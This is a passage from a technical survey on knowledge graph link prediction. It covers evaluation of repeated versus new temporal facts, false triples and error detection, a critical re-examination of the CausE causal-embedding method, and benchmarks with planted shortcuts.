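A model can score well even on Hits@10 by copying past answers without considering when they occurred. In ICEWS14, 43% of test queries have between one and ten past answers. If the right answer is among them, listing them all guarantees a hit. The rule learner TLogic had a Hits@10 of 98.1% on queries of this kind and 46.0% on the rest.

### Scoring repeated and new facts separately

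Toutanova and Chen could remove inverse relations from FB15k, but deleting repeated facts from a temporal graph would destroy the evidence that forecasts depend on. It is better to keep the history and divide the test queries. If a share R of the test facts are repeats, then

$$\text{MRR} = R \cdot \text{MRR}_{\text{repeated}} + (1 - R) \cdot \text{MRR}_{\text{new}}$$

Without the common-answer component, the recurrency baseline had an MRR of 0.363 on ICEWS14. This version gives every new triple a score of zero, so nearly all of its MRR comes from the 52.4% of facts that are repeats, and its MRR on those must be about 0.69. *DyHist* (2026), which introduces a neural forecasting model, reports an MRR of about 0.7 on repeated facts and 0.3 on new ones. If the two studies' data are comparable, an overall score would not show that the neural model is hardly better than the baseline at predicting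 repeats and that almost all of its advantage comes from new facts.

Separating repeated links from new ones can also show that a model has improved only on repeats. *Vocabulary-Free Next-Event Prediction on Temporal Graphs* (2026) compared its model, GTGT, with a rule that ranks past destinations by how recent they are. On flight data, GTGT was better on repeated links, with an MRR of 0.931 against 0.872, but the recency rule was better on new ones. On cryptocurrency data, the two were equal on repeated links and GTGT was better on new ones, with an MRR of 0.317 against 0.283.

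Evaluations on knowledge graphs should also distinguish new triples from new pairs of entities, because a new triple may link two entities with a long shared history. For example, when a politician consults someone they have often met for the first time, only the triple is new. CountTRuCoLa's results suggest that such pairs account for much of what models gain beyond repetition on ICEWS14. Claims that a model predicts new connections should therefore be based on its score on pairs with no earlier link of any kind, compared with the recurrency baseline's score on the same pairs.

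*Strikingness-Aware Evaluation for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Huang, Zhang and Wei, 2026) proposes a single score that gives surprising events more weight. Simple rules about past events are used to estimate how expected each event was, and the most surprising events count 11 times as much as the least surprising. For example, France consulting Germany has a surprise value of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Malaysia signing an agreement with Hong Kong has 0.682. On GDELT, the recurrency baseline had a higher ordinary MRR than a neural model called LogCL (0.244 against 0.237), but a lower weighted MRR (0.165 against 0.195).

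The weights agreed fairly well with the judgments of six graduate students. But because the weights come from rules about past events, the events that rule-based methods predict best get the least credit, so the metric itself causes some of the baseline's drop in score. The weighted score also depends on how much extra weight surprising events should get, which will differ between users. Reporting separate scores for repeated and new facts lets readers decide that for themselves.

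## False triples in the training data

Inverse relations, common answers and repeated facts can mislead a model even when every triple is true. Many graphs also contain false triples, and a model trains on them as positive examples because nothing in the data marks them as false.

### Where false triples come from

Many of the errors come from software that extracts triples from text. NELL, a knowledge graph that such software builds from web pages, contains a triple in which the city of Murdoch controls News Corporation. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising*, point out that the triple should refer to the businessman Rupert Murdoch. When an extractor merges two things with the same name into one entity, it attributes facts about one to the other.

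Other triples start out true and become outdated. An undated triple giving a footballer's club becomes false when the player transfers. People also damage graphs on purpose. *Does William Shakespeare REALLY Write Hamlet?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work on detecting vandalism in Wikidata.

Researchers estimate error rates from samples because checking every triple by hand would be too expensive (*KGEval*, 2016). *Efficient Knowledge Graph Validation via Cross-Graph Representation Learning* (2020) gives an estimate for YAGO. *Sparsity and Noise* (Pujara, Augustine and Getoor, 2017) gives ranges for NELL from an evaluation with 11,000 human labels.

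| Graph | Built from | False triples |
|---|---|---|
| YAGO | Semi-structured content | about 5% |
| NELL, confident extractions | Web text | 15% to 25% |
| NELL, all extractions | Web text | 55% to 65% |

A commonly quoted figure is that 26% of NELL's triples, or about 600,000, are false. *Contrastive Knowledge Graph Error Detection* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) and *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) both give this figure. It is close to the error rate for NELL's confident extractions and far below the rate for all its extractions.

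Language models now extract triples much more accurately. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 triples that a language model extracted for a research assistant and found problems in 2.4%. In 1.48% the source text did not directly state the relation, in 0.65% the triple had no basis in the text, and in 0.27% the meaning or direction was slightly wrong. This check compared the triples with their sources, so a triple that copied a false statement would have passed.

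### How one false triple moves an embedding

Suppose TransE minimises the squared error and the entity vectors stay fixed. The best vector for a relation with n triples then minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t}_i \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\mathbf{t}_i - \mathbf{h}_i)$$

so the best relation vector is the average difference between tail and head. If a false triple replaces one of the n true ones, the vector shifts by

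$$\Delta \mathbf{r} = \frac{(\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{h})_{\text{false}} - (\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{h})_{\text{true}}}{n}$$

In the toy graph, Lyon is at (1, 5), France at (3, 5) and Greece at (3, 2), and the vector for located_in is (2, 0). The false triple (Lyon, located_in, Greece) has a difference of (2, −3), so replacing a true triple with it shifts the relation vector by (0, −3)/n, where n is the number of located_in triples. With five triples, the vector moves to (2, −0.6) and the prediction for every true triple is off by 0.6, compared with 0.0006 if there are 5,000 triples.

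The same reasoning applies to entities. With everything else fixed, an entity's best vector is the average of the positions that its triples imply, so a false triple moves the vector most when the entity has few triples. According to Pujara and colleagues, the average entity appears in 79 triples in FB15k but only three in NELL165, an early version of NELL. A single false triple would therefore have about 26 times as much influence on the average entity in NELL165 as in FB15k. NELL165 also has far more false triples than FB15k.

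Real training is more complicated, because the entity vectors also change and most models use another loss. Under the logistic loss, a false triple with a score of −3 has about as much effect on the embeddings as 20 true triples with a score of 3. Exceptions to a shortcut also have a large effect because they score low, and the loss treats a rare true fact the same way as an error.

### Experiments with sparse and noisy graphs

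Pujara and colleagues trained four embedding models on NELL165, in which they estimated that 65% of the triples were false. They then used the models to separate true from false among 4,500 facts that people had labelled. The best model, STransE, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.784, and TransE had 0.726. Using the extraction software's confidence alone gave 0.873, and a probabilistic system that also checked the facts against rules about relations and types reached 0.891.

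All four embedding models had an F1 score of 0.783 (F1 combines precision and recall). Calling every fact true would give the same score if 64% of the labelled facts were true, so the models may have done no better than that. However, they were at a disadvantage because they didn't use the extractor's confidence.

NELL165 is both sparse and noisy, so Pujara and colleagues separated the two problems with experiments on FB15k. In one, they deleted triples either at random or one whole relation at a time. With half the triples gone, Hits@10 was up to 60% higher after deleting whole relations than after deleting at random. In another, they corrupted triples by replacing an entity or relation. All four models did worse with corrupted triples than with the same number deleted.

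They also removed 300,000 triples from FB15k and gradually added triples back, corrupting some of them. TransE improved steadily when few of the added triples were false, and improved slightly even when 90% were false. A large, unreliable graph may therefore be better than a very small, accurate one. FB15k probably exaggerates this benefit, since a restored true triple is often the reverse of a test triple.

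Later work also found that models can tolerate a good deal of random noise. Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, tested five models on five datasets, replacing the head or relation in 1% to 64% of training examples. On four datasets, nearly all the models clearly declined at 32% and 64% noise. Two models began to decline at 8% noise on FB15k-237, while noise had little or no effect on scores for an extract from NELL. Small amounts of noise sometimes improved scores, which the researchers attribute to less overfitting.

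This experiment probably understates the harm from false triples in a real graph, which stay false in every pass through the data. Kapoor and colleagues corrupted a random share of each training batch, so even at the 32% level a model would train on the correct version of an example in about two thirds of its passes.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors partly cancel out. Suppose 500 of a relation's 5,000 triples are false, and in each false triple the difference between tail and head is off by 3. If all 500 are off in the same direction, the relation vector shifts by 500 × 3/5,000 = 0.3. If the directions are random, the typical shift is only √500 × 3/5,000 = 0.013.

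Extraction errors are often systematic. A program that mistakes Rupert Murdoch for a city may do so whenever it processes a similar sentence. The resulting false triples are then consistent with one another, and a model can learn them as a pattern.

Most of the link prediction experiments test only random corruption. These include Pujara and colleagues' FB15k experiments, Kapoor and colleagues' tests, and the noise test in Zhang and Zhang (2023), *CausE*, which replaced 1% to 10% of training triples at random. The NELL165 experiment included real extraction errors, but it couldn't separate their effect from that of sparsity, and it evaluated existing candidate facts rather than predictions of new ones. Results at a given level of random noise are therefore a poor guide to how models perform on a graph with the same share of extraction errors. False triples chosen deliberately to change a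 prediction do more damage than random ones.

### Giving doubtful triples less weight

Xie and colleagues modified TransE to give each triple a confidence that multiplies its contribution to the loss. Every triple starts with a confidence of 1. The method multiplies this by 0.9 each time the triple fails to outscore an artificial negative by the required margin, and adds 0.0001, up to a maximum of 1, each time the triple succeeds. Ten failures reduce the confidence from 1 to 0.35, and restoring it takes about 6,500 successes.

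A fuller version also uses paths of one or two links between the head and tail. For example, if John was born in Athens and Athens is in Greece, this path supports the triple (John, nationality, Greece).

To test the method, Xie and colleagues added false triples to FB15k. They replaced an entity only with one that had filled the same position in the relation, so a false triple might pair *Hamlet* with the wrong writer but not with soccer. The table gives Hits@10 for the version without paths.

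| False triples added, relative to true ones | TransE | TransE with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | not reported |
| 10% | 59.8% | 61.8% |
| 20% | 56.3% | 59.5% |
| 40% | 51.8% | 56.9% |

The method recovered about 40% of the loss at each noise level. Adding paths didn't improve link prediction further, but it helped identify the false triples. The researchers ranked the training triples from worst fit to best. In the top part of the list, cut off where it included 10% of all the false triples, 84% to 94% of the triples were false.

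Errors are unusually easy to find in FB15k. Most of its true triples have a reverse copy, which counts as a path between the two entities, while the added false triples generally do not. The method might therefore do worse on a graph without this redundancy.

### Detectors that compare two views of a triple

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to two views of the same item and different vectors to views of different items. Zhang and colleagues used it in an error detector called CAGED. One view of a triple comes from other triples that share its head, and the other from triples that share its tail. For (Lyon, located_in, Greece), one view would reflect facts about Lyon and the other facts about Greece. If the two views have dissimilar vectors, CAGED gives the triple low confidence. It also lowers the confidence of triples that fit TransE's formula badly.

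Zhang and colleagues added false triples until they made up 5% of each graph, then checked how many of the 5% of triples with the lowest confidence were false:

| Method | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 48.8% | 33.1% | 38.3% |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 57.4% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| CAGED | 59.5% | 46.9% | 51.6% |

Each method flags as many triples as there are false ones, so these figures are also the share of false triples that each method found. The test counts every original triple as true. Some of the originals in NELL-995, an extract from NELL, are false, so the test penalizes a detector for flagging them.

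### Checks against text and language models

Replacing an entity in a triple at random often produces an error that is easy to spot. Liu, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption*, also tested detectors on two harder kinds of error. For the first, they chose a replacement that had already appeared with the relation, favouring entities whose descriptions resembled that of the original. For the second, they took wrong answers from TransE's top ten predictions for held-out triples, to imitate a graph completed with a link predictor.

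Their own detector, CCA, uses the language model BERT to read the names and descriptions of entities. It hides one end of a triple and measures how well it can reconstruct the missing entity from the text and, separately, from the neighbouring triples. It also uses contrastive learning to compare the two sources of evidence. KG-BERT, an earlier model, relies on text alone. Each method flagged 5% of the triples, and the table shows what share of those were false. Random flagging would give 5%.

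| Graph and method | Random errors | Similar errors | TransE's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 72.6% | 30.4% | 12.5% |
| FB15k-237, CAGED | 75.8% | 33.1% | 12.6% |
| FB15k-237, KG-BERT | 67.4% | 33.6% | 19.9% |
| FB15k-237, CCA | 76.8% | 45.3% | 24.0% |
| WN18RR, TransE | 43.4% | 35.1% | 31.4% |
| WN18RR, CAGED | 48.6% | 38.8% | 37.3% |
| WN18RR, KG-BERT | 80.6% | 63.3% | 59.9% |
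| WN18RR, CCA | 80.7% | 65.7% | 54.5% |

Text helped most on WN18RR, where entities have few links. On FB15k-237, it helped little with random errors but more with the harder kinds. Even so, CCA missed three quarters of TransE's wrong answers there. Some of those answers may have been true but missing from the graph. Safavi and colleagues had people check confident predictions that weren't in a graph, and a substantial share were true.

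Newer language models know far more than BERT, but they still make mistakes when they check facts. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) uses the models' verdicts to decide which triples people should check. It groups a graph's triples so that those with similar verdicts are together, and people then label a sample from each group.

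Suppose a language model marks 90% of a graph's triples as true and the other 10% as doubtful, and that 2% of the first group and half of the second are false. The overall error rate is then 6.8%. If people draw 28% of their sample from the doubtful group and weight the results accordingly, they need to label only about half as many triples as with a simple random sample to get an equally precise estimate. The language model's mistakes don't bias the estimate, because the error rate within each group comes from people's labels.

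Marchesin and colleagues' method estimates how many triples are false, but it doesn't identify all of them. It improved on earlier methods across six graphs with more than 20 million triples in total. Marchesin and colleagues consider language models too unreliable to estimate accuracy directly, because the models hallucinate and have gaps in their knowledge.

### Why a model misses errors it has already fitted

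An embedding model trained on a false triple has adjusted its vectors to make that triple look plausible, so using the same model to find false triples is circular. In the earlier example with five triples, the false triple misses its target by 3 before the relation vector adapts to it and by 2.4 afterwards. If the relation had only two triples, one true and one false, both would miss by 1.5, and their errors would not show which was false. A real model can also move the entity vectors, which may reduce the error on a false triple almost to zero.

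Sun and colleagues showed this without adding false triples to the benchmarks. They counted the training triples that each trained model still rejected, meaning it scored them below 0.5. DistMult accepted nearly every training triple, rejecting an average of 1.5 of the 154,213 triples in NELL-995 and 3.2 in FB15k-237. R-GCN, a graph neural network, rejected an average of 1,185 triples in NELL-995, but the number varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 676.

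Their own method makes memorising harder. It selects a small set of triples and tries to reconstruct the whole graph from them, using entity types, such as city or person, instead of a separate vector for each entity. Any triple it can't reconstruct may be false. It flagged about 25 triples in NELL-995, including the one about the city of Murdoch, and the number was stable between runs. But 25 is less than 0.02% of the triples, so if even 1% were false, the method would miss nearly all of them.

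Held-out scoring is a more general way to reduce the circularity. It divides the triples into, say, ten parts, trains on nine and scores the tenth, and repeats this until every triple has a score from a model that never trained on it. In the five-triple example, holding out the false triple would mean that the relation vector came only from the four true ones, and the false triple would miss by the full 3.

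Held-out scoring works only if the remaining data don't contain the same error. If the graph also stores the reverse of a false triple, or repeats it under a near-duplicate relation, the model can still learn the error from that copy. Keeping a triple and its copies in the same part of the data avoids this. Repeated extraction errors are harder to group because they may concern different entities.

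Held-out scoring also can't correct a model's general biases. A model that predicts "dollar" for every film will give a high score to a false dollar budget whether or not it has trained on that record. Liu and colleagues took TransE's wrong answers to held-out queries, so TransE had scored them as plausible without training on them. Finding such errors requires other evidence, such as text, or a model that makes different mistakes.

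### What cleaning costs

Deleting suspicious triples also removes true facts. Deleting the 5% of NELL-995 triples that CAGED scored as least trustworthy would remove about 7,700 triples, nearly half of them from the original dataset rather than errors the researchers had added.

Cleaning becomes less worthwhile as graphs become more accurate. On FB15k-237, CAGED flagged 59.5% of the false triples and about 2.1% of the others. *A Tale of Two Graphs* found a false-triple rate of 2.4% for language-model extraction. If CAGED kept its FB15k-237 rates on a graph with that many false triples, only 41% of the triples it flagged would be false, so deleting them all would remove more true facts than errors.

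True facts with little support elsewhere in the graph are most at risk of being flagged as errors. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles to tell isolated facts from errors. They list 27 triples that it flagged in NELL-995 and describe more than half as not noise. The list includes the Detroit Tigers playing baseball and Idaho bordering Oregon. People can also mistake true triples for errors. Liu and colleagues list (George Lopez, profession, Disc jockey) as an error in FB15k-237 because they say the answer should be "Comedian", but a person can have both professions.

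Sparse data can also hide real errors. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a false triple connected two entities that had 15 and 17 links, in a graph where the average was 45. CAGED, which uses only the graph's structure, ranked the triple 35% of the way down the list of suspected errors, where nobody would be likely to check it. CCA, which also uses the descriptions, ranked it in the top 2.2%.

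Deleting only the most suspicious triples can limit the damage. Of the 1% of NELL-995 triples that CAGED scored as least trustworthy, 85% were false, but these made up only 17% of all the false triples. *Guiding Graph Embeddings using Path-Ranking Methods for Error Detection in noisy Knowledge Graphs* (2020) found similar precision on real errors in a graph extracted from text. Annotators judged about 8% of the lowest-scoring triples correct and more than 85% wrong, including one that listed Denmark as a part of neurons.

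Reducing a triple's weight is less drastic than deleting it, because its confidence score can recover. The survey *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to clean a graph before training, and notes that this method may discard many triples, including correct ones.

Cleaning the data can also strengthen a shortcut, because the exceptions that would correct it look like errors. A detector that judged the film budgets in FB15k-237 by how well they fit the usual pattern would first flag the 46 that aren't in dollars. If someone deleted those, all the remaining budgets would be in dollars, and a model trained on the cleaned data would have no examples showing when another currency is right.

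## CausE: separating causal from misleading features in embeddings

Zhang and Zhang's method, CausE, keeps every triple but gives each entity and relation two vectors, one meant to hold the features that ought to decide a prediction and the other to absorb those that mislead it. By contrast, deleting suspicious triples or giving them less weight requires identifying them first.

Their example is a small graph about animals that contains the false triple (Human, prey_on, Mouse) and records that tigers and cats both belong to the family Felidae. For the query (Tiger, prey_on, ?), a model trained on this graph may predict "Mouse". Zhang and Zhang attribute this error to the false triple and to the similarity between tigers and cats, which they call a trivial pattern.

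However, that likeness is often useful. It is good evidence that tigers eat meat and have claws, and it leads to a wrong answer only for some relations, so it is hard to assign the feature permanently to one vector or the other.

### Confounders and backdoor adjustment

A confounder is a common cause of two things and can make them correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose a dataset has 50 Indian films, 40 of them in Hindi, and 50 American films, 5 of them in Hindi. Of the Indian films, 90% have budgets in rupees, whether or not they are in Hindi, and none of the American films do.

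Of the 45 Hindi films, 36 (80%) have rupee budgets, compared with 9 of the other 55 (16%). Language predicts currency, but making an American film in Hindi would not change the currency of its budget. The country of production is the confounder because it affects both language and currency. Language ← country → currency is a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow pointing into language.

Causal inference writes do(C) for setting C by hand, which cuts the arrows that point into it. Backdoor adjustment estimates the result without an actual experiment. The ordinary and adjusted probabilities of an outcome Y are

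$$P(Y \mid C) = \sum_s P(Y \mid C, s)\,P(s \mid C), \qquad P(Y \mid do(C)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid C, s)\,P(s)$$

where s runs over the values of the confounder. The first formula weights each country by its share of Hindi films, which gives 0.9 × 40/45 = 0.80. The second weights each country by its share of all films, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The adjusted figure for films in other languages is also 0.45, so language has no effect. The calculation works because we know that country is the confounder and have it on record for every film.

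In CausE, the training triples determine both the causal embeddings C and the confounder embeddings F. Both determine the score S, and the score determines the prediction Y. The backdoor path from C to Y therefore runs C ← triples → F → S → Y. Zhang and Zhang call F the confounder. Strictly, the common cause is the set of triples, but adjusting for F also blocks the path. Their version of the formula is

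$$P(Y \mid do(C)) = P(Y \mid S)\sum_{d} P(S \mid C, d)\,P(d)$$

where d runs over the possible confounder embeddings. All these variables except the triples are parts of a model or its output. Cutting the path would change which vector determines a prediction, but it would not reveal what causes tigers to hunt one animal and not another.

### Two embeddings, three scores and five losses

CausE can use any of the usual score functions and applies it to each triple three times. The causal vectors give the causal score, the confounder vectors give the confounder score, and the sums of the two give the intervention score. For an entity or relation e, the sum is

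$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{inter}} = \mathbf{e}_{\text{caus}} + \mathbf{e}_{\text{conf}}$$

Five losses then train the vectors:

1. The causal loss raises the causal scores of true triples and lowers those of negatives.
2. The confounder loss makes the confounder score of a true triple equal to the average score of its negatives.
3. The intervention loss does the same as the causal loss, but for the intervention scores.
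4. The first auxiliary loss pushes the causal scores of true triples above their intervention scores.
5. The second auxiliary loss pushes the intervention scores of true triples above their confounder scores.

The confounder loss for one triple should be

$$\Big(f_{\text{conf}}(h,r,t) - \sum_{i} p_i\, f_{\text{conf}}(h'_i,r,t'_i)\Big)^2$$

where the negatives have weights p that add up to 1. The paper prints the causal score in this formula, although its text calls for the confounder score. As printed, the loss would train the causal vectors to score true triples and negatives alike, which is the opposite of what the causal loss does. This is almost certainly a misprint.

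Even the corrected formula does not force the confounder vectors to capture misleading features. If every entity had the same confounder vector, the vectors would hold no information about the entities, but replacing one entity with another would leave the confounder score unchanged, so the loss would still be zero.

Some of the losses oppose each other. With TransE, the intervention loss pushes the distance of a true triple below a margin γ, while the first auxiliary loss pushes it above γ. If the second auxiliary loss has the matching form that the paper describes, it also lowers the distance. With equal weights, the three losses balance when the distance is ln 2, or about 0.69, below γ. No loss raises the causal distance of a true triple in this way, so the design tends to make the causal score higher than the intervention score.

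A larger problem is that CausE skips the sum in the adjustment formula. The formula combines each causal embedding with many possible confounder embeddings, but CausE adds only the entity's own. In the film example, this would mean looking up each Hindi film under its own country, which gives the unadjusted 80% again.

Sui, Lin and colleagues had already tested the importance of this step in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (2021). Their method, CAL, classifies whole graphs. It splits each graph into a causal part and a trivial part, adds the causal part to the trivial part of another graph chosen at random, and trains the network to give the same answer whichever trivial part is added. When they paired the parts in order instead of at random, accuracy dropped severely, although it stayed above that of an ordinary network.

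### The reported results

Zhang and Zhang tested CausE on FB15k-237 and WN18RR. On FB15k-237, it raised the MRR of TransE from 0.279 to 0.332 and that of ComplEx from 0.278 to 0.324. They also claim a 13.5% gain for DistMult in the text, but their results table shows a rise from 0.281 to 0.298, which is 6%.

The improvement over the best competing model was much smaller. CausE reached 0.355 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.351 for PairRE, a model with two vectors per relation, and 0.486 on WN18RR, compared with 0.482 for DualE. RotatE had a higher Hits@10 on WN18RR, at 57.1% compared with 56.2% for CausE. CausE's best results must have used the score function of PairRE or DualE, because its results with the other three score functions are lower. The project's code page lists training scripts only for TransE, DistMult and ComplEx.

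To measure what each loss contributes, Zhang and Zhang removed them one at a time from the ComplEx version on WN18RR:

| Version | MRR |
|---|---|
| All five losses | 0.467 |
| Without the causal loss | 0.458 |
| Without the first auxiliary loss | 0.454 |
| Without the confounder loss | 0.453 |
| Without the second auxiliary loss | 0.446 |
| Without the intervention loss | 0.427 |

The CausE paper concludes from the last row that causal intervention is very important. But the intervention loss is an ordinary link prediction loss applied to the sum of the two vectors, so training with it is much like training an ordinary embedding. The causal loss, which trains the supposedly causal vectors by themselves, mattered least.

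Other ways of combining the vectors gave 0.454 (subtraction), 0.439 (multiplication) and 0.433 (concatenation). The subtraction result is odd because training could largely compensate by reversing the sign of every confounder vector. (With ComplEx, this would also reverse the confounder scores, so the two versions are not identical.) If such a small change lowers the score by 0.013, drops of 0.009 to 0.014 from removing a loss are hard to interpret, especially without results from repeated runs.

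In the noise test, Zhang and Zhang replaced 1% to 10% of the training triples at random. Scores fell gradually, and the CausE versions of ComplEx on FB15k-237 and DistMult on WN18RR stayed ahead of the ordinary versions. This lead doesn't show that CausE resists noise, because a model that is better on clean data will often stay ahead when both decline. CausE's scores would have to fall more slowly than those of the ordinary versions. The test also left out systematic errors, which do more harm than random ones.

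### Better training gives the same gains

Zhang and Zhang write that they took the baseline results from the original papers. This can't be literally true for TransE, which was published in 2013, two years before FB15k-237. The source of the baseline results matters because training methods for embedding models improved a great deal in those years, and CausE uses one of the newer techniques.

That technique comes from *RotatE* (2019), which introduced the model of the same name. It gives more weight to negatives that the model currently scores as plausible, since obviously false ones contribute little to training. The paper also retrained TransE and ComplEx this way to check that RotatE's advantage did not come from the training alone. Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020), in *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!*, searched a wide range of losses, types of negatives and other settings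 for each of five older models.

The table compares the MRR of CausE with these retrained models, none of which separates causal from misleading features:

| Dataset and model | Baseline in the CausE paper | With CausE | Retrained in *RotatE* | Retrained by Ruffinelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.279 | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.313 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.281 | 0.298 | not retrained | 0.343 |
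| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.278 | 0.324 | 0.319 | 0.348 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.223 | 0.228 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.444 | 0.447 | not retrained | 0.452 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.449 | 0.467 | not retrained | 0.475 |

In all six rows, at least one ordinary model does as well as CausE or better. The 0.223 for TransE on WN18RR comes from a model with only 50 dimensions. CausE's largest gain, over TransE on FB15k-237, disappears once the baseline uses the same kind of loss. The retrained TransE has a higher Hits@10 than CausE, at 53.1% against 51.7%.

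CausE's best results were not the highest reported. Ruffinelli and colleagues list an earlier, very large version of ComplEx with an MRR of 0.370 on FB15k-237 and 0.490 on WN18RR. They also found that RESCAL, a model from 2011, reached 0.357 on FB15k-237 with modern training, slightly above CausE's 0.355.

Splitting an embedding can help for reasons unrelated to causality. *DisenE* (2020), by Kou, Lin and colleagues, divides each entity's embedding into several parts, such as one for David Beckham's family and another for his work, and selects which parts to use for each relation. This version of TransE had an MRR of 0.357 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.332 for the retrained TransE. The design also suits the tiger example better, because the model can leave out the tiger's likeness to cats for relations where it misleads and use it for others.

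This doesn't prove that CausE's losses are useless, since the studies used different settings and CausE might also improve a better-trained model. A fair comparison would train the ordinary model with the same loss and tune it as carefully. It would also double the length of that model's vectors, because CausE stores two vectors for every entity.

### Where a shortcut would end up

CausE's confounder loss penalises confounder vectors that help to tell true triples from negatives, so it defines misleading features as those that don't help with this task. This definition doesn't fit most of the shortcuts described so far, because a shortcut does help to separate true triples from negatives, at least on the training data.

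In FB15k-237, for example, the dollar is the answer to nearly every query about film budgets. A feature that marks the dollar as the usual answer therefore separates most of the true budget triples from their negatives. Minimizing the causal loss favors this feature in the causal vectors, while minimizing the confounder loss discourages it in the confounder vectors. If the losses work as intended, this shortcut ends up among the "causal" features.

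The test set would not reveal the mistake, because it has the same bias. Always answering "dollar" is right for 146 of the 151 test films, while a model that ignored the shortcut and got 90% of films right would score lower, at about 136. A higher score therefore can't show that a model has dropped the shortcut.

Judging by the published figures, CausE seems to have kept a known shortcut on WN18RR, where about a third of the test triples have their reverse in the training data. With ComplEx, CausE had a Hits@1 of 43.6%. If it had got all the queries in that third wrong, it would have needed 66% on the rest, where Rossi and colleagues found that ordinary ComplEx scores only 16%. CausE far more likely answered nearly all the queries in that third correctly, as ComplEx does.

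Zhang and Zhang present a plot of the embeddings as evidence that the separation worked. The causal vectors form distinct groups by entity type, while the confounder vectors are closer together and more mixed. But we would also expect this pattern if the confounder vectors contained very little information. Grouping similar entities more tightly is also an odd result for a method meant to stop a model from treating similar entities, such as tigers and cats, alike.

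### Graphs with a planted shortcut

Researchers can test such claims more directly by adding a shortcut to the data. Sui and colleagues built 8,000 artificial graphs, each with a small pattern that determined its class and a larger structure that did not. In the most biased version, 90% of the graphs in the "house" class had a tree as the larger structure, compared with 10% in each of the other three classes. The test set had no such bias.

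| Network | Accuracy, no shortcut in training | Accuracy, 90% of houses with trees |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90.9% | 86.0% |
| GCN with CAL | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| GIN | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| GIN with CAL | 96.9% | 95.3% |

The first column of results is a control, since its data has no shortcut. CAL still improved GCN by 4.2 percentage points there, so only part of its 7.3-point gain on the biased data can come from removing a shortcut. The evidence from GIN is clearer, because CAL added 0.2 points without the shortcut and 5.6 with it.

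As expected, CAL also less often mistook other graphs containing trees for houses, which was the ordinary GCN's main error. CAL raised accuracy on eight real datasets too, and Sui and colleagues conclude from this that changes between training and test data are widespread. That inference has the same weakness as the one for CausE, because nobody planted the shortcuts in those datasets or checked what they were.

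A harder benchmark, Spurious-Motif, comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*. Each of its 18,000 graphs joins a base (tree, ladder or wheel) to a motif (cycle, house or crane), and only the motif determines the label. In training, the base matches the motif with probability b:

$$P(\text{base}) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if it matches the motif} \\ (1-b)/2 & \text{for each of the other two} \end{cases}$$

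In the test set, bases and motifs are independent. If b is 0.9, a rule that uses only the base is right for 90% of the training graphs but only a third of the test graphs.

Wu and colleagues' method, DIR, selects the edges that seem to matter and combines them with the remaining edges of other graphs. It then minimises the average and the variance of the error across these combinations. If a prediction depends only on the edges that matter, changing the rest of the graph should make no difference.

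Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, built on a later method called GSAT, which gives every edge a weight for its importance. They pass the weighted graph through the same network again and multiply the new weights by the old ones, so that an edge can lose importance but never regain it. The test accuracies are:

| Method | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
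|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.7% | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| DIR | 45.5% | 43.4% | 39.9% |
| GSAT with GIN | 52.7% | 49.1% | 44.2% |
| GSAT with GIN, repeated weighting | 53.4% | 47.9% | 44.0% |

At b = 0.9, ordinary training does no better than guessing among the three classes, as expected of a model that uses only the base. The other methods do better but are still wrong more than half the time. The shortcut is only part of the difficulty, since ordinary training reached only 43.0% accuracy even when the training data had no bias. Wu and colleagues had also made the test harder by including graphs with larger bases.

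The benchmark records which edges belong to the motif, so researchers can also measure how well a method identifies them. At b = 0.9, repeated weighting raised the AUC for ranking motif edges above the others from 0.72 to 0.80, but the network did not classify graphs more accurately. DIR had an AUC of 0.49, about chance level, even though its accuracy was higher than that of ordinary training.

### Later causal methods for graphs

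Several newer methods apply the same ideas to other tasks. *CEGRL-TKGR* (2024) splits the features in a temporal knowledge graph into causal and confounding ones. Unlike CausE, it combines them by random addition and trains the model to give the right answer despite this mixing. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) moves from classifying graphs to predicting numerical values for them. *Knowledge Graph Completion with Counterfactual Augmentation* (Chang, Cai and Li) adds artificial "counterfactual" relations to a knowledge graph and trains a graph neural network on these and the real ones.

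The method closest to textbook backdoor adjustment changes the data and does not split the embeddings. *Influence of Backdoor Paths on Causal Link Prediction* (Jaimini, Henson and Sheth, 2024) used simulated videos of moving objects, along with people's ratings of how far one event in a video was responsible for another. The researchers used 764 small graphs based on these ratings, with links from causes to effects. If one event had caused two others, for example, it created a backdoor path between them. The researchers removed the backdoor paths that ran between the training and test data, then trained standard embedding models to predict the missing causal links.

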